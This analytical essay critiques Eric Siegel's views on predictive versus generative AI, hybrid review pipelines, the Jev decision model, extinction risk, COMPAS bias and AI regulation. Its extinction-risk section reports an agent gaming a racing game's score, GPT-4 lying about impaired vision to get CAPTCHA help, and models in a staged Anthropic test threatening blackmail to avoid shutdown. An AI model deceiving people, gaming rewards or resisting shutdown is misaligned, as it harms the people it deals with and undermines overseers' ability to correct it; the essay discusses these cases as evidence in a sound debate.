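A predictive model still differs from a generative one because it scores a defined event, and the company later learns whether that event happened. The company can therefore measure the model's error rate on past cases before launch. A page of generated advice has no single outcome to compare it with, so it is harder to know when it is safe to stop checking.

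Autonomy is also an awkward measure of value. Suppose a coding agent does work that would take a programmer eight hours, and the programmer spends an hour reviewing all of it. The agent has saved seven hours, but its autonomy is zero if autonomy means the share of work nobody checks. A thermostat is completely autonomous and saves very little labour. Siegel also asks how much work a system can automate, which is a better measure because it counts the labour saved.

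In the DeepSeek article, Siegel illustrated far-fetched belief in AGI with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AGI has not arrived, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In stating his paradox, Siegel wrote that generative AI generally needs human supervision at each step and for each output. Supervision at each step is no longer always necessary, since GPT-6 Astra did its physics calculations without human hints and people only had to check the finished answers.

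### Narayanan and Kapoor's opposite ranking

Siegel's ranking also assumes that predictive systems make good decisions without human intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor share his dislike of "AI" as an umbrella term but doubt that predictive AI works. According to Collins, they particularly doubt predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will break bail conditions.

One reason *AI Snake Oil* gives is that an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. It describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The records correctly showed that these patients had done well, but that was because hospitals gave them extra care. A hospital that used the score to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. Another reason is that people's lives are hard to predict. In a contest run from Princeton, 160 teams used thousands of facts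 about each family to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades, and the best models barely beat a simple formula with four inputs.

Siegel would accept much of this. He recommends uplift modelling, which addresses the first problem, and he says there is a limit to how well anyone can predict human behaviour. The disagreement is largely about stakes. A retailer can profit from a model that is wrong about most individuals as long as it beats the average, but that does not help a defendant jailed on a wrong prediction. Siegel's ranking is reasonable for letters and advertisements, but theirs is much safer for bail, where running predictions without review is more a danger than an achievement.

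### How hybrid AI works

To make language models more reliable, Siegel proposes pairing them with predictive models, an approach he calls hybrid AI. In a 2026 Forbes article that Machine Learning Times reprinted, he wrote that an error rate of 5 percent or even less can rule out full autonomy in work such as processing healthcare claims. In the hybrid approach, the language model produces an answer for every case, and a predictive model then estimates the risk that each answer is wrong. The company sends the riskiest answers to its staff and lets the rest through.

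Suppose a company uses a language model to handle 10,000 claims, and the model gets 5 percent, or 500, wrong. The company can afford to review 2,000 claims, and the 2,000 with the highest risk scores contain 80 percent of the errors. Reviewers catch every error in the claims they review, each review costs $2 and each error costs $50. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Claims reviewed | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Error rate in unreviewed claims | Total cost |
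|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 5% | $25,000 |
| 2,000 at random | 100 | 400 | 5% | $24,000 |
| 2,000 riskiest | 400 | 100 | 1.25% | $9,000 |
| All | 500 | 0 | – | $20,000 |

Random review catches some errors but doesn't change the error rate among the unreviewed claims. Selecting claims by risk cuts that rate to a quarter, from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. In general, if a fraction *e* of all outputs are wrong and staff review a fraction *r* that contains a fraction *c* of the errors, the error rate in the rest is *e*(1 – *c*)/(1 – *r*), which here is 0.05 × 0.2/0.8.

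The result depends heavily on *c*. If the riskiest 2,000 claims held only 40 percent of the errors, 300 errors would go undetected and the cost would be $19,000, barely less than the cost of reviewing everything. Language models often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a good risk score may be hard to get. Building one also takes data, since Siegel's own rule is that a predictive model needs a few thousand examples of the event it predicts. At a 5 percent error rate, a company would have to check 40,000 outputs to collect 2,000 errors, and the next version of the language model might make different errors.

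### Jev and the return of prediction

In September 2026 the startup TypeSafe released a model, Jev, that seems to avoid the need for all that data. Daws (2026), in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*, reported that one of ChatGPT's inventors had founded the company. Jev reads text and returns a probability for each of several answers the user has listed in advance, such as "spam" and "not spam". Rašić (2026), in *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model*, describes it as closely related to language models but more like BERT, an older family of models for sorting text. Unlike BERT, which needs fresh training for each task, Jev takes instructions. TypeSafe advertises it as 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper, mainly because it doesn't have to generate text.

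Machine Learning Times featured a Forbes article on the model that autumn, *Jev Fever: Predictive AI Is Superhot Again*. The title presents Jev as predictive AI, which Siegel favours, and Jev does return odds on individual cases, as predictive AI should. But it blurs the distinction between predictive AI and language models that he had drawn a year earlier in Machine Learning Times' *For Managing Business Uncertainty, Predictive AI Eclipses GenAI* (2025). He argued there that language models are not suited to such odds without special modification, and that each predictive project has to be highly customised. Jev is a modified relative of a language model, and people use it without customised training.

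Language-based systems have also become better at forecasting events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions about future events, and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind the specialised ones. This does not refute Siegel, who has always distinguished forecasting from scoring individual customers. A system that can estimate who will win an election may not be able to identify which of a million customer accounts are about to cancel.

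Jev's probabilities are also less dependable than they look. TypeSafe advertises them as calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the emails given a 70 percent chance of being spam really are spam. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no model can guarantee this for data it has never seen. Jev gives an email the same score at every company, but if one company receives far more spam than another, that score cannot be right for both.

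A test by the software firm Verne supports Molas. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, used Jev to sort customers' messages into 77 types. Jev was right 97.5 percent of the time when it reported a probability of 1.0, but only 44 percent of the time when it reported one between 0.6 and 0.7. Adjusting the probabilities with 50 labelled messages cut the error by a third.

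This is less of a problem for hybrid AI than it sounds. If a company sends the riskiest fifth of its cases to staff, it only needs the scores to put the cases in the right order, and Jev's confident answers were much more reliable than its doubtful ones. But if it reviews every case above a fixed risk, it needs accurate probabilities, and therefore some labelled data of its own. For example, if a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, a review pays for itself once the risk of error reaches 4 percent.

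Large technology companies soon followed TypeSafe. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft had built a rival for jobs such as routing and verification in the work of AI agents, which is close to what Siegel means by hybrid AI. By November OpenAI and Cloudflare also had competing products, according to Rao (2026) in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, so the maker of ChatGPT was itself selling per-case scores. The new models also attracted hype, which Ewerlöf (2026), in *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, declared over within about a month. Ewerlöf considers Jev a general-purpose classifier that is less useful because it isn't trained on any particular task. Siegel gives much the same reason for customising each predictive project.

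## Extinction risk, algorithmic discrimination and what to regulate

Siegel thinks the fear that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity is ludicrous. He is much more worried about ordinary predictive models, which already influence who gets a loan, a job or parole, and which can discriminate. His advice to lawmakers follows from both views.

### The 2019 case against extinction risk

In *AI is a Big Fat Lie*, Siegel describes a theory he rejects. In this theory, a machine becomes competent enough to improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and it soon far exceeds human abilities. A small error in its goals could then kill everyone. Siegel parodies this with a machine that people order to make as many rubber chickens as possible. It builds an industry that produces 40 trillion of them and drives humanity extinct as a side effect.

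Siegel makes four claims against the extinction risk. First, machine learning is not heading toward humanlike thought, so no machine will be able to propel itself to superintelligence. Second, a superintelligence that killed everyone by accident would have to be a "really really stupid" one, which sounds like a contradiction. Third, when a system goes wrong, people take it offline and fix it. Fourth, the famous people who worry, among them Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, are not machine learning experts. Siegel expects errors in self-driving cars and medical automation to kill people, but not on a catastrophic scale unless human attackers intend it.

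In July 2024 Siegel tied "warnings of a robopocalypse" to the Great AI Myth, the belief he thinks also produces the industry's promises of greatness. His later articles on AGI, including the 2025 article on DeepSeek and *The AI Paradox*, do not discuss extinction. His June 2026 article on superhuman adaptable intelligence only dismisses "sci-fi, tipping-point singularity hype".

Shortly before *The AI Playbook* came out, Siegel said in Fast Company's *Today’s AI won’t radically transform society, but it’s already reshaping business* that he was not claiming a machine could never, in theory, be as capable as a human. His case is therefore that the danger is remote, but he doesn't give a probability, which matters a great deal when extinction is at stake.

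### Competence without good aims

The claim about where machine learning is heading rests on the intelligence spectrum fallacy, but AI could be dangerous without thinking like a human. A machine that could break into computer networks, design pathogens and persuade people to help it would be dangerous even if it lacked common sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have such uneven abilities.

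Self-improvement also needs only skill at programming and machine learning research. In reply, Siegel could cite *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which argues that the intelligence explosion I. J. Good proposed in 1965 had gone sixty years without empirical support. It therefore ranks superintelligence as a speculative risk, unlike lost jobs and concentrated power, which people can already observe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That judgement is out of date, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. AI is now contributing to its own improvement, although this is not yet an intelligence explosion.

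Siegel also wrote in 2019 that no advance had given any hint of the "secret sauce" that would produce common sense. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi similarly argues that forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this reasoning nobody could forecast any invention without already knowing how to build it. Häggström is right, and such forecasts can therefore be reasonable, but his reply doesn't show that the 2030 forecasts are.

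Siegel confuses competence with good aims when he alleges a contradiction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make paper clips. In Brookings's retelling, the machine takes resources from every other activity. People would want to stop it, but that would mean fewer paper clips, so the machine has a reason to fight them. Carrying out this monstrous plan would take a great deal of intelligence.

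Siegel makes the same point on a smaller scale in his own work. BizML requires teams to define the target precisely, because a model will learn whatever target they give it. In *4 Ways Machine Learning Can Perpetuate Injustice* (Machine Learning Times, 2024), an excerpt from *The AI Playbook*, he warns companies that optimising "only for a single objective such as improved profit" will have dire ramifications.

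Siegel could answer that a machine capable of taking over the world would know that nobody wanted 40 trillion rubber chickens. Language models do usually work out what a loosely worded request means, which makes Bostrom's scenario of a machine that takes its instructions literally less plausible than it was in 2014. But a system can represent what people want and still not act on it.

Brookings describes two small cases in which a system reached its goal in a way its developers did not want. One group trained an agent to collect points in a computer racing game, and it learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. Another group told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and the model got help by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. Neither case came close to killing anyone, and Siegel could reply that the developers noticed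 what had happened.

### When switching a system off works

Taking a faulty system offline works well for most of the models Siegel helps companies deploy. If a mailing model fails, sales fall, a manager notices, and the company goes back to mailing the whole list. This works because someone sees the fault in time and is able and willing to act.

Those conditions do not always hold, even for simple models. Siegel's main example of discrimination is COMPAS, a model that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was already in use when ProPublica reporters exposed its unequal errors in 2016. In 2020 Siegel still described it as a product sold to law enforcement across the United States. Although people had noticed the fault, nobody with the power to withdraw the model had done so.

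Fixing a language model is harder than fixing a mailing model. In his DeepSeek article, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, Siegel wrote that such a model can "only be observed, not dissected", so people can only test it for effectiveness and safety, as they do with drugs. Engineers therefore have to change the training or add safeguards and then test again, because they can't repair the faulty part directly. The tests are also less informative if the model cheats.

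A capable system might also resist being shut down. Anthropic reported that in a staged test its models sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he shut them down. Siegel could fairly reply that the company found this behaviour in a test and published it, which is how oversight should work. His claim is least convincing for a system that thousands of businesses depend on, since switching it off would be very expensive and its owner might delay it.

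Siegel's exception for human attackers also covers more risk than he seems to notice. If people could deliberately use machine learning to cause a catastrophe, more capable models could increase that danger whether or not AGI ever arrives.

### Whether machine learning experts share the fear

Siegel's remark about expertise was incomplete even in 2019. Hawking had issued a warning in 2014 with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. Many more experts have since joined them. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

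In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, though not everyone who wants a slower pace expects extinction. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people with impressive forecasting records also take superintelligence seriously.

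Other experts agree with Siegel. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Since experts disagree, their credentials cannot settle the matter.

Siegel could instead argue that insiders are poor judges. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) tells readers who hear of a 10 percent chance of doom by 2030 to ask what data the number comes from and who gains if people believe it. She notes that one alarming word from an executive whose company is about to go public can change the world's conversation.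 In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport considers Anthropic's staff "far too weird" to be trusted to act reasonably.

These are good reasons to be suspicious of a number, but Siegel would have to reverse his position to use them. In 2019 he objected that the people who were worried did not work in machine learning, and he would now have to object that they do. Véliz's questions about who gains also apply to Siegel, who sells the alternative, practical machine learning.

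### The harms Siegel takes seriously

Siegel wrote in 2024 that he had spent a considerable part of the past decade on the ethics of machine learning. He starts from the premise that a company using a predictive model is "governing", because the model controls access to credit, work, housing and even freedom. *6 Ways Machine Learning Threatens Social Justice* (Siegel, 2020) describes six dangers.

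The plainest form of algorithmic discrimination is a model that takes race or another protected characteristic as an input. Siegel imagines telling a man at a parole hearing that the algorithm took seven points off his score because he is Black. In *Blatantly Discriminatory Machines*, Machine Learning Times' reprint of his San Francisco Chronicle article, he complains that some data scientists want to allow such models. Leaving race out does not solve the problem, because other facts about a person can stand in for it. The result may be what he calls machine bias, in which a model wrongly flags members of one group more often than those of another. He treated this as the central ethical issue in a 2024 interview for Deloitte's *AI Ignition*. He said that any model will make mistakes, as people do, so the question is whether the harmful ones affect one group more than others.

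A model can also work badly for people who are scarce in its training data, as when face recognition fails more often for Black people. An accurate model can also reveal something private, such as a pregnancy or a plan to quit a job. Siegel's most alarming example is China, where officials use face recognition to track the Uighurs, a persecuted minority. One Chinese company advertised that its software would alert the police if six Uighurs appeared within 20 days in a neighbourhood where one had lived before.

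Secrecy makes all of this harder to challenge, since a defendant who cannot inspect a model cannot dispute its score. The last danger is predatory targeting. An insurer may learn from its model that elderly customers rarely shop around, which gives it little reason to keep their premiums down. A company can use the models Siegel recommends for finding customers who are about to leave to identify the loyal ones it can overcharge without losing them.

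### Why COMPAS makes unequal errors

According to Siegel, COMPAS has a false-positive rate of 23.5 percent for white defendants and 44.9 percent for Black defendants. These are the shares of defendants not arrested again whom the model wrongly flagged. He later said the model "wrongly jails" Black defendants more often. That overstates its role, because a judge decides whether to jail someone and the score only informs the decision.

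Siegel notes that some crime models have unequal false-positive rates even though a flag is equally likely to be right for either race. This sounds impossible but follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who will be arrested again. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of those people the model misses, so it correctly flags *p*(1 – FNR) of the group. Precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flags that are right. For every correct flag there are then (1 – PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 – *p*, the share of the group who will not be arrested again, gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

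FPR = *p*/(1 – *p*) × (1 – PPV)/PPV × (1 – FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor makes their false-positive rates differ. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 3,000 defendants, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 630 |
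| Wrong flags | 700 | 420 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Will not be arrested again | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The flags are right equally often for both groups, but an innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Lowering that group's false-positive rate to 20 percent while keeping precision at 60 percent would mean missing 70 percent of its future arrests, compared with 30 percent in the other group. The more common remedy is to raise the cut-off for the first group. Its flags will then normally be right more often than the other group's, so precision is no longer equal.

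The base rates may be misleading because they measure arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference in arrests comes from the patrols. Arrests are then a poor label for crime, just as medical spending is a poor label for medical need. A model can predict arrests with equal precision for both groups and still pass on the bias in the arrest records.

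### Siegel's four standards

Siegel thinks corporate promises to be "fair" and "accountable" are mostly theatre, because they do not commit a company to anything specific. In the 2024 excerpt he proposes four standards that he calls "necessary but not sufficient":

- ban models that take protected characteristics as inputs;
- balance false-positive rates across protected groups;
- give people a right to an explanation of decisions that algorithms make about them, at least in the public sector;
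- diversify the teams that build models.

These four proposals are much more definite than the promises he criticises. In the conflict over COMPAS, the second puts the interests of people who would be wrongly flagged ahead of equal precision, which is defensible when a wrong flag can lead to someone losing their freedom. But none of the four would stop an insurer from overcharging loyal elderly customers.

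The ban on protected inputs is also hard to combine with balanced error rates. A company cannot measure the balance without knowing each person's group. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports an expert consensus that withholding race from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects. Discarding that information makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

Siegel can accept all of that, since his ban covers what goes into the model, not what an auditor records. But if the audit finds a gap, the simplest correction is to give each group its own cut-off. Race would then affect the decision even though it is not an input to the model. Two defendants with the same score could get different results because one is Black and the other white, which is very close to the parole hearing Siegel imagined. He seems to recognise the tension, since he has also published his 2018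 article on predictive policing under the title "Justice Can't Be Colorblind".

Another correction uses race only during training. Developers penalise the model when its false-positive rates differ between racial groups, but the finished model never receives anyone's race. This technically meets both standards, though it usually makes the model less accurate. The law professor Yang proposes statistical methods that remove both the direct effect of race and its effect through other facts, without treating individuals differently because of their group. In one method of this kind, the model estimates the effect of race separately, so that facts such as an address do not absorb it, and then scores everyone as if they were the same race. That would comply with Siegel's ban, but it would not necessarily equalise the false-positive rates, because the groups could still differ in other ways that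 predict arrest.

So the two standards are compatible only if Siegel allows developers to use race when they train and audit a model. He would need to say so, particularly because American law may forbid that use. Xiang (2022) finds that most techniques for reducing bias use protected characteristics or stand-ins for them, while anti-discrimination doctrine strongly favors decisions that ignore them. Xiang warns that courts could permit biased algorithms and forbid the techniques for correcting them.

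### Whether to regulate "AI"

In a 2019 essay, Siegel argued that lawmakers should regulate specific problems, such as biased decisions and autonomous weapons, rather than "AI", because a vague term makes any rule less effective and less credible. His 2023 argument that "AI" has no satisfactory definition explains why he considers the term vague. In 2024 he added that belief in AGI misguides legislation.

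This is good advice on algorithmic discrimination. In his Scientific American article *How to Fight Bias with Predictive Policing*, he discusses Dartmouth research that found simple models predicted crime as well as the leading commercial software. A short formula could therefore do the same harm as a complicated program, yet its seller could say it isn't AI. A law about scores used in parole decisions would cover both.

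The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a harder test of Siegel's argument. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

"Superintelligent" is vague in the way Siegel objects to. Bostrom's definition, which Brookings quotes, requires a computer system to "greatly" outperform human thinking in almost every domain that matters. A court applying this definition would have to decide how much is "greatly" and which domains count. A ban that applied only once such a system existed might also come too late, which is a reason to name precursors. Traits are easier to regulate if inspectors can test for them separately.

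Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill covers too much. This complaint differs from Siegel's, because if people can tell that a definition covers existing products, it has a meaning, and Congress could narrow it. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That is closer to Siegel's advice because it names an activity, but it still needs a clear limit. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a strict reading would ban much of their everyday work.

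Before Sanders introduced the bill, some critics of AI hype objected on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that he concentrated on doom and mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Siegel would probably agree, and rules for particular uses would deal with most of the harms he lists. Such rules would do less about a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Siegel can leave that gap in the law only because he is confident that no such model is coming.
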